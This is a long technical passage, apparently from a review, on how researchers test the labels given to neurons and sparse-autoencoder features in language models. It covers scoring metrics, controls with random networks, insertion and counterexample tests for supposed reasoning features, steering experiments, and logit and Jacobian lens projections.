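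This evidence does not show that the model uses the feature. The autoencoder learns from activations alone, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that does not affect what the network does. So they calculated the feature's effect on the logits, which takes little more than multiplication in a one-layer model. The effect was close to zero for most tokens, but the feature clearly raised the logits of a small, separate group made up of Arabic characters and the tokens that help spell them. When the researchers removed the feature while the model was reading Arabic, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

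These output effects are strong evidence for the label because the autoencoder's training did not use them, so they could have contradicted it. But Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to check. A feature for fantasy games, to use their example, has no block of characters to test it against, so researchers have to rely on example inputs and label scores.

### When the examples mislead

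The Arabic-script feature was less specific when it fired weakly, and for other features the drop is much larger. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that it named after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay on that work, points out that the median text activating the feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own automatic rating. The name fits only very high activations, which the essay roughly estimates from a graph at less than 10% of the total. The essay warns against using such features as alarms. If a "code error" feature also fires weakly on many other inputs, a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses real errors.

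In a reply to the essay, another researcher agreed that people shouldn't interpret a feature by its maximum activation, but argued that strong activations matter more to the model and that each firing should be weighted by its size. This weighting can greatly change how well a label seems to fit. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens about other things. Only 10% of its firings fit the label, but they supply 64% of its total activation. The weighting is easy to defend in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues have a looser argument, which they admit is not conclusive, since later layers may use weak activations for something else.

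The choice of text matters as much as the choice of threshold. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated single units of the language model BERT. A unit's top sentences could share a clear, simple pattern in one dataset and a different but equally clear pattern in another. Two careful people using different datasets would have given the same unit different labels, each supported by good examples.

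Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the few sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers only a narrow slice of English. The sentences furthest along one direction might all be about travel in a collection of questions, but about battles in an encyclopedia. Holding back part of a dataset for scoring would not help, because that part covers the same slice. The researchers recommend testing a label on several datasets.

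A unit may also depend on something that none of its top examples contain. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons in image classifiers that fire when a concept is absent. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive input from something else. For example, a classifier that has to tell Irish setters from similar breeds can use a setter's snout as evidence for a setter and another breed's snout as evidence against one.

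Hesse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small hand-built network that detects motion, modelled on a circuit in the fruit fly. One of its outputs is the amount of left-to-right motion minus the amount of right-to-left motion, so it is 0 when both are equally strong. Its strongest examples show left-to-right motion, as would those of a detector that ignores right-to-left motion, so the examples don't distinguish the two. Hesse and colleagues propose searching for inputs that minimize the activation before the ReLU. In the motion network, this search found right-to-left motion.

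Statistics on where a neuron fires cannot show that a concept suppresses it. Earlier researchers had given some neurons labels containing "not", such as "water and not blue", but Hesse and colleagues note that such a label means only that the neuron's activity and the excluded concept do not overlap. The concept may have no effect on the neuron. To show that it lowers the activation, one has to add it to an input and measure the change.

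### Scores that miss a wrong label

A useful score should at least fall when a label is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how easily a score can fail to do this, using six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of firings that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures on which the neuron fires | Overlap |
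|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It alone picks out "pet". The share of firings that fit, which is the neuron's precision as a detector, is what people measure when they look through the top examples and count how many match. On that measure "animal" does as well as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall, because they treat the label as the predictor and the firing as the thing to predict.)

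Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for metrics. In one, they removed a neuron's correct label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which made the label too narrow. In the other, they added the label to random inputs until twice as many had it, which made it too broad. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Five of the 18 metrics passed, including correlation and overlap. One that failed was the share of a neuron's firings that fit the label, which never dropped when the label became too broad. They present passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a metric is good.

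The sampling method also matters. Correlation detected the broader label for 99.9% of neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled the inputs evenly, but for only 60% when they took half the sample from the inputs with the highest activations and half at random. Bills and colleagues used this mixed sampling, as did Bricken and colleagues when they scored labels automatically.

Scoring a label only on the tokens where a unit fires most strongly and a random sample of others can hide the label's errors if the unit seldom fires. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on 10 tokens out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. Over all the tokens, the correlation between the label and the unit's activations is 0.71. But if the label is scored on the 10 tokens where the unit fires and 10 chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that the sample contains none of the wrongly covered tokens,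 and then the correlation is 1. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 units scored well originally, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate label with a sound score might describe something that training had no part in. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by labelling features of networks that could not have learned anything. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

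| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Random | Trained |
| Fully random | Random | Random |
| Start of training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token |

In the two randomised versions, the random numbers had the same average and spread as the trained weights they replaced. Heap and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on each version's residual stream at many layers, and drew 100 random features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote the labels and took the fuzzing test.

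Labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, across model sizes and layers. Only the noise control scored much lower. Standard measures of the autoencoders' quality, such as how well they reconstruct the activations, followed broadly the same pattern.

The features suggest why. At layer 20 of the fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "Stark" in text about Tony Stark, the town of Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer's label for it was about people or entities with authority over something. Another feature, in a model with random layers, fired on "tasks". A random network has learned nothing about these words, but it gives every occurrence of "Stark" the same embedding, and enough of that vector remains after 20 random layers for an autoencoder to pick it up. In the noise control, a token has no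 fixed vector, and the scores fall. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve a sparse structure already present in text, or create some of that structure themselves. Their experiments with small artificial examples gave some support to both ideas.

They also found a difference between trained and random models that the average scores did not show. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token in its top examples, then computed the entropy, −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The random models' features that did fire on many different tokens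 tended to have poor labels, while some such features in the trained model had labels that predicted their activation well.

A high average label score is therefore not evidence for or against an autoencoder having found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders on trained models may well capture more. The result is more troubling for a single unit, because it shows that a correct label cannot by itself establish that the unit has a role. "Fires on the word 'tasks'" is a correct label for a feature of a network whose layers do no useful work. The evidence for the Arabic-script feature is stronger because it also includes the feature's effect on the output. An untrained network predicts badly with or without any given feature, and there would be no reason to expect a feature that fires on Arabic to raise the logits of Arabic tokens.

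*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this result in a longer history of false findings. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out regions of the salmon's brain as predictive of the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for their number, and testing 100 locations at the usual 5% level will produce about five positive results by chance.

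The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are all random. It averages the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for correlations with whether the review is positive. Several directions in several layers correlate with sentiment at the 5% significance level, but as with the salmon, a correction for the number of tests should remove them. The paper also trains a probe on the same activations, and the probe predicts sentiment better than chance. Unlike the correlations, this result reflects real information in the activations, because positive and negative reviews contain different words and even random layers preserve some information about the input words. The probe shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, not that the network computes it.

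The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, rather than with chance. If a probe is right 70% of the time on a trained network and 65% on a random one, training needs to explain only the difference of five percentage points. When the paper made this comparison for probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. Randomising a single block of layers can also help show where a property arises, and testing a half-trained copy of the model can help show when. The paper calls these comparisons a low bar, since a finding can be stronger in the trained network than in a random one and still have several incompatible explanations.

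Another control keeps the trained model but makes part of the autoencoder random, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one variant, the encoder keeps its random starting weights, so each feature reads a random direction, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder. In a second, the decoder's directions stay random. In a third, the decoder's directions can move only slightly from their random starting points. On Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, these autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90.

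The BERT illusion would lead one to expect roughly this result, because texts beyond a high enough threshold along an arbitrary direction will often have something in common. The handicapped autoencoders also matched the ordinary ones on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. A good result on either an input-based test or an editing test is therefore weak evidence that training the autoencoder found the right units.

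### Newer measures of monosemanticity

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, addresses the scoring of labels for features that fire rarely. If a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample may contain no firing, and a label that always predicts "no" looks perfect. The paper's method, DAME, shows a language model three texts, on which the feature's activation is low, medium and high, and asks it to put them in order using only the label. Guessing succeeds one time in six. The researchers tested DAME on 80 artificial features, giving each a true label and a false one that swapped the medium and high cases. DAME scored the true label higher for all 80, while scores based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22.

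The paper then ranks features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation of all features. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it is absent in about a third of the autoencoders. The paper describes the dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but a feature can have a large share of the autoencoder's activation and little effect on the model's output.

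DAME scores only the input side. The paper separately compares the directions that features write, and one pair shows that features with different inputs can have similar outputs. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times and coincided only 7 times, so any input-based measure would count them as separate units with separate labels. But their output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model where neither feature was active raised the logit of "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The test covered only one pair, one target word and 18 prompts, but its result is the reverse of the case of the two chemistry neurons, which fire alike and write opposite things.

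*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, from November 2026, measures something else again. Its *stability* score concerns whether one can tell a set of directions apart when several are active at once. If at most K are active at a time, it is enough that no two of them overlap by more than

1 / (2K − 1),

which for K = 20 is about 0.026. The score reflects how large a part of the data meets this condition. The paper computes overlap in a way that takes the model's activations into account, so that even neurons, whose directions are at right angles in the ordinary sense, can overlap. Neurons scored low on stability. Features from existing autoencoders did better but reconstructed the activations less faithfully, and a new type of autoencoder did well on both counts, with a stability above 98 out of 100 in all eight settings.

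More stable directions also had clearer meanings, and the paper argues that a direction must be stable to have a single meaning, since one that can't be told apart from a combination of others has no meaning of its own. But the score depends on the geometry of the directions, not on the subject of the texts or the behaviour of later layers, so a set of directions could score 100 and include some that no later layer uses.

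## Evidence from inputs altered on purpose

Ordinary text rarely contains passages that could distinguish a detector of chemistry from a detector of the word "solvent", but a researcher can write them. The researcher can take a chemistry passage on which the unit fires and replace "solvent" with "the liquid that dissolves it", or take a recipe and insert the word "solvent". The rest of the passage stays the same, so any change in the unit's activation comes from the alteration.

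| Passage | Detector of the word | Detector of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, with "solvent" | fires | fires |
| The same passage, with "solvent" reworded | silent | fires |
| Recipe | silent | silent |
| The same recipe, with "solvent" inserted | fires | silent |

Insertion tests whether the cue is enough to make the unit fire, and rewording tests whether the unit can fire without it. A unit that fires on the word and also on chemistry without the word would pass the rewording test but fail the insertion test, because the word alone makes it fire. A researcher can also start from the label and look for counterexamples by writing texts that fit the label but don't make the unit fire, or texts that don't fit the label but do make it fire.

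### Features found near reasoning words

These tests matter most for labels that name an activity, because a text about an activity usually has a characteristic vocabulary. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long *trace* of their working before they answer, and the traces are full of words like "wait", "maybe" and "however". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, took such words as signs of the moments when a model is reasoning. They compared R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the traces. Then they looked for features that were active around those words, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features trained on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. Their measure is

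ReasonScore = P × H^0.7 − Q.

P is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and Q is its share everywhere else. H is an entropy that is 0 if the feature is active around only one of the words and 1 if it is equally active around all ten. If it is equally active around only two, H is 0.30, which cuts P to 43% of its value.

Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest scores, read examples of each and looked at how each affected the logits. They judged that 46 of them tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. But the score was bound to favour features that fire near these words, so a feature that only detects hedging words would also score well.

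### Three criteria, and a test by insertion

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- *Reasoning specificity*: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation*: it does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
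- *Semantic invariance*: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

They used the first criterion to select candidates. The reasoning texts came from a set of hard mathematics problems with detailed traces and from a set of general questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d,

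d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the two groups pooled. If activations followed a bell curve in both groups, a d of 1 would mean that a random reasoning text had a higher activation than a random other text about 76% of the time. The top 100 features in each of the main experiments had an average d of between 0.68 and 1.04.

A contrast like this picks up anything that differs between the two sets of text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, a small study by Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), had the same problem when it looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad. Some features did separate the two, but 99% of the good solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A simple classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning block was closed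 and whether there was a boxed answer also separated them fairly well.

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into texts from the Pile. They had eight ways of doing this. Some put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or swapped them for random words. Others inserted two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase, in some cases with the words that usually come before. For each feature they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again by Cohen's d, and kept the largest effect from any of the eight methods. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, with 100 candidates in each. Added together, they come out like this:

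| Largest d | Class | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 18% |
| below 0.2 | context-dependent | 26% |

In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. Ma and colleagues give this range for all 22 of their configurations, which also include six on other models and two that ranked features by other measures. But their detailed results for those eight range from 43% in two runs on Gemma 2 models to 96% with one of the alternative rankings.

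Keeping the best of eight attempts makes an effect easier to find, but with 500 texts on each side, chance would produce a d of 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A bigger worry is that a "weakly token-driven" feature, with a d of 0.3 for example, responds to the inserted words but may respond more to something else. Activations in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct support this concern. In the layer where insertion worked least well, the average activation rose from 417 on unaltered text to 550 with the inserted tokens, almost the 558 found on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to only 69, against 144 on reasoning text. Even in this layer, insertion could match the strongest activations but not the typical ones.

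Putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features in that layer. These models process text from left to right, so tokens at the start have no earlier text before them, and a feature that fires there is responding to the inserted tokens alone. "Fires on certain words" is therefore a much better label than "reasoning" for the 44% with large effects.

### Counterexamples for the remaining candidates

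The context-dependent features needed a different test, since inserting a few words did not change their activation. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 features from each combination, 248 in all, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some of the texts that activated it. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting, then wrote five false positives, which contained that pattern but no reasoning. It also wrote five false negatives, which paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples, keeping the meaning but avoiding the pattern.

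If a feature's highest activation on reasoning text was 1,000, its activation had to exceed 500 on a false positive and stay below 50 on a false negative. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and usually needed one or two. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature. The same procedure on the three additional models also found none.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired on traces in which the writer planned an explanation. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detected sentences in which someone states a purpose and then the steps they must take first and next. The feature also fired strongly on a passage about tourists who first need to cross a jungle to reach a ruined temple. Another feature fired on "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, and also on instructions for packing china.

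The false positives are hard to dispute, though someone could argue that planning a route to a temple is a kind of reasoning. The false negatives are more doubtful. In one original trace, the writer notes that Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and works out that the problem calls for subtraction. The paraphrase gives the same numbers but only states that subtracting one from the other yields the answer. If "reasoning" means deciding what to do, the paraphrase removed part of what the feature was supposed to detect.

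Gemini also wrote the hypotheses, produced the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) shows how people can check texts written by a model. A language model that was given no label for a feature wrote new texts similar to those that activate it. Human judges, who did not know which texts were generated, then rated how well the new texts matched the originals. They found 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features, not the generated texts.

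### Why a sparsity penalty might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why autoencoders might learn cues. Suppose the model's activation on any piece of reasoning is the sum of two parts. One is a cue such as "wait", which always points in the same direction with size a. The other is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. This second part has an overall size of about b, but it points in a random direction each time within a space of n dimensions, so its typical size along any one dimension is only b/√n. The autoencoder has one feature for the cue and one for each of the n dimensions, all at right angles. If it could use them all freely, it would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

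The penalty on activations stops it from doing so. If the true amount along a feature's direction is x, the best activation z for that feature minimises

(z − x)² + λ|z|,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For positive x and z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero when z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative amounts work the same way with the sign reversed (the theorem allows negative activations). Every amount therefore shrinks by λ/2, and small amounts disappear.

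Let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.5, so that every amount shrinks by 0.25. The cue goes from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size, whatever n is. The varying part does worse the more dimensions it is spread over:

| Dimensions (n) | Typical size along each | Squared size kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.24% |

With 100 dimensions, the varying part exceeds 0.25 along only about one dimension at a time. The theorem shows that the share kept is at most 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b) and φ is the standard normal density. For n = 100, u is 2.5 and the limit is 1.4%, and the limit falls exponentially as n grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero.

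The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all pieces of reasoning have in common. If a model's activations also moved a fixed distance in a "revise the plan" direction whenever it backtracked, keeping that direction would add as little to the penalty as keeping the cue, so the penalty would not remove it. The theorem therefore explains why an autoencoder would learn the cue if nothing else were constant, but experiments have to test whether anything else is. The theorem also assumes that the features' directions are given, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn them. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests.

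### What happens when researchers amplify the features

Galichin and colleagues have a different kind of evidence. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations at twice the feature's maximum strength while the model solved problems. The tests were AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems; MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question four times and the most common answer counted. These are four of the features they tested:

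| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per trace on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and traces 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. The largest gain, on AIME with feature 61104, was four more problems solved, and the traces became slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the better scores. Galichin and colleagues first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, where nine improved accuracy by at least half a point and eight reduced it by up to four points. They carried forward the nine best, so the gains on MATH-500 are probably somewhat inflated. This selection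 does not inflate the gains on the other two tests.

To check when the features appear, they also trained an autoencoder on the base model, before its reasoning training, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original autoencoder, and only 4% did after further training on reasoning text in the base model. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% did. This is decent evidence that the features belong to something the model acquired in reasoning training, though that could be just a new way of handling the word "wait".

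Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call these changes minimal in their abstract, which understates a fall of 24 points. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. The experiment does show that amplifying these features at that strength doesn't improve reasoning.

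The two sets of steering results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models and from features selected in different ways. The insertion tests come closer to a direct comparison, since Ma and colleagues ran them on the same autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained. Inserted tokens activated 77% of the candidate features with one dataset and 59% with the other, and none of the 40 features then given the counterexample test passed it. But Ma and colleagues tested the features with the highest Cohen's d, not the 46 features chosen with the help of ReasonScore.

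Ma and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both sets of findings. Suppose a feature detects "wait" and its direction makes "wait" more likely as the next word. Amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the rest of the model, if it has learned to recheck work after that word, will then do so. On this account, the feature's direction can affect how the model reasons, as Galichin and colleagues claim, even though the feature does not detect reasoning, as Ma and colleagues claim. Amplification at twice the maximum may, however, have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

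### Are the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict and acknowledge that it excludes features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. It would also miss any reasoning spread over many features, none of which would meet the definition alone, so their result applies only to single features with a single meaning.

Requiring semantic invariance raises a further problem, because a feature can stop firing on a paraphrase for reasons unrelated to meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep only the k features with the highest scores on each input. A feature in these autoencoders may drop out because another feature now scores slightly higher. When they raised k from 32 to 128 in autoencoders for GPT-2, the chance that a rarely active feature stayed active on a paraphrase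 fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues add that some features may properly encode wording, in which case they should drop out when the wording changes.

This is a weak defense of the features that Ma and colleagues tested. They paraphrased the texts that activated each feature most strongly, where a slight change in ranking should matter least, and required the activation to fall to a twentieth of its maximum.

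Features also often keep firing on new text with a similar meaning. Tian and colleagues tested 1,347 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 whose labels scored at least 0.9, and all but 82 fired on more than half of the new texts. This test is easier because the new texts could reuse the original vocabulary. Tian and colleagues had also already removed rare features and those that stopped firing when an example was shortened.

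*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the criteria can be met. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the average activation over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on single tokens. They tested whether the autoencoders could detect backtracking without cue words such as "wait", as when a text describes a traveller who finds the road blocked and turns back to try another. With the cue words removed, one of their autoencoders still detected 66% of the cases of backtracking, while two ordinary token-level ones detected less than 5%. These detection rates do not account for false alarms. Some of the failures that Ma and colleagues found may therefore come from training autoencoders on single tokens, and not because the model lacks such information.

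The criteria therefore seem about right for testing the label "reasoning". Someone who uses such a feature to monitor a model needs to know whether it will miss reasoning in unfamiliar words or fire on packing instructions. The criteria are too strict only as a test of whether a feature matters to reasoning, because all three concern when the feature fires. A feature that detects the word "wait" would fail them, but it could still be the part of the model that makes it reconsider the problem.

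A feature could also pass every test and have no such role. It could fire on all backtracking, in any wording, and on nothing else, but later layers might not use its output. Two neurons with the same input side would respond identically to every altered passage, even if their output vectors were opposite.

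## Evidence from weights and from what a unit writes

We can tell those two neurons apart with a little arithmetic on their output vectors, which are part of the network's weights, without using any text.

### Turning an output vector into a list of tokens

*Vocabulary projection* calculates a unit's direct effect on the logits of all tokens at once:

scores = W_U · norm(w).

Here w is the unit's output vector, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies to the residual stream before its last step. Sorting the tokens by score puts those the unit raises most first and those it lowers most last. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the same calculation for the whole residual stream and called it the *logit lens*. Many researchers now use that name for single units too.

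Take a stream of only three numbers and a unit with w = (1, −1, 0), and leave out the rescaling:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Change in logit at an activation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sodium | (2, 0, 1) | +2 | +3 |
| potassium | (2, 1, 0) | +1 | +1.5 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| dude | (0, 2, 1) | −2 | −3 |

At an activation of 1.5, the unit multiplies the odds of "sodium" against "the" by e³, about 20, and at −1.5 it divides them by the same factor. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so for them the bottom of the list matters as much as the top. Only differences between scores matter, because raising every logit by 2 would leave the probabilities unchanged.

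The list leaves out a unit's effects through later layers, so it is least reliable for units in early layers. A unit in layer 3 could have scores close to zero for every token and still raise the model's final score for "sodium" through a neuron in layer 20. The list can also have "sodium" at the top even though a later layer removes what the unit wrote.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that adds the indirect routes. They consider a tiny nudge to the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how the stream after the last layer moves, both at that position and at later ones. For tiny nudges the answer is a matrix, the Jacobian. Each of its entries gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the earlier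 stream. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t.

The result is one matrix per layer, J_ℓ. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, multiplies a vector by this matrix before the unembedding, so a unit's scores become W_U · norm(J_ℓ w). No layers follow the last one, so J is the identity matrix there and the J-lens gives the same list as vocabulary projection.

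In the example above, suppose the neuron in layer 20 turns the early unit's vector into a push towards "sodium" at half strength in 40% of contexts, and doesn't respond to it in the rest. The average push is 0.2 of the original strength, and "sodium" now appears at the top of the unit's list. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately, because they want to know what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, apart from its use on one prompt. But averaging can also hide a use. If later layers turned the vector into a push towards "sodium" in half of all contexts and an equal push away from it in the other half, the pushes would cancel and the J-lens would show nothing, although the unit had a strong effect every time.

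The method is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, and its lists are noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions whose Jacobians corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. Elie, who had an AI agent run follow-up experiments on open models, points out in *J-space, open models* that the choice of text matters too. In those experiments, a nudge's effect on the output was at most a quarter as large at the next position as at its own. By November there were enough variants that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*, which loosely defines a lens as something whose output is "maybe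 causally relevant". The same caution applies to single units, because the J-lens predicts the effect of a small push in an average context, and a unit may push hard in unusual ones.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. Their main example is a neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, although its automatic label doesn't mention the name. The neuron does this by subtracting its output vector, w, so "John" should be at the bottom of the list for w, among the tokens that w lowers. Anyone who read only the top of the list would miss it.

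Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If that holds up, much of the polysemanticity that researchers have reported since 2020 is in what neurons fire on. But the figure depends on the J-lens, which can identify only meanings that tokens express. A vector that adds "John" and also does something no token expresses would count as having one meaning.

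They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This seems to conflict with the usual explanation for why the logit lens fails, which is that representations change from layer to layer. Both can be true if most layers share a set of directions with each other but not with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their lists switch to the predicted next token only in the last few layers.

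Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. So one neuron's output list is a readable but usually incomplete account of how the model recalls the fact.

### Labels written from outputs

A language model used as an explainer can label a unit from either a list of tokens or example texts. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from the two sources. Their first token-based method gives the explainer the 50 tokens at each end of the unit's vocabulary projection. The second, TokenChange, holds the unit's activation at a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. TokenChange therefore includes the effects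 of later layers on the vector, but it requires running the model.

The researchers put each label through two tests. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. For the output test, they amplify the unit while the model that contains it continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two other units drawn at random. A judge model reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits, so a guess would be right one time in three.

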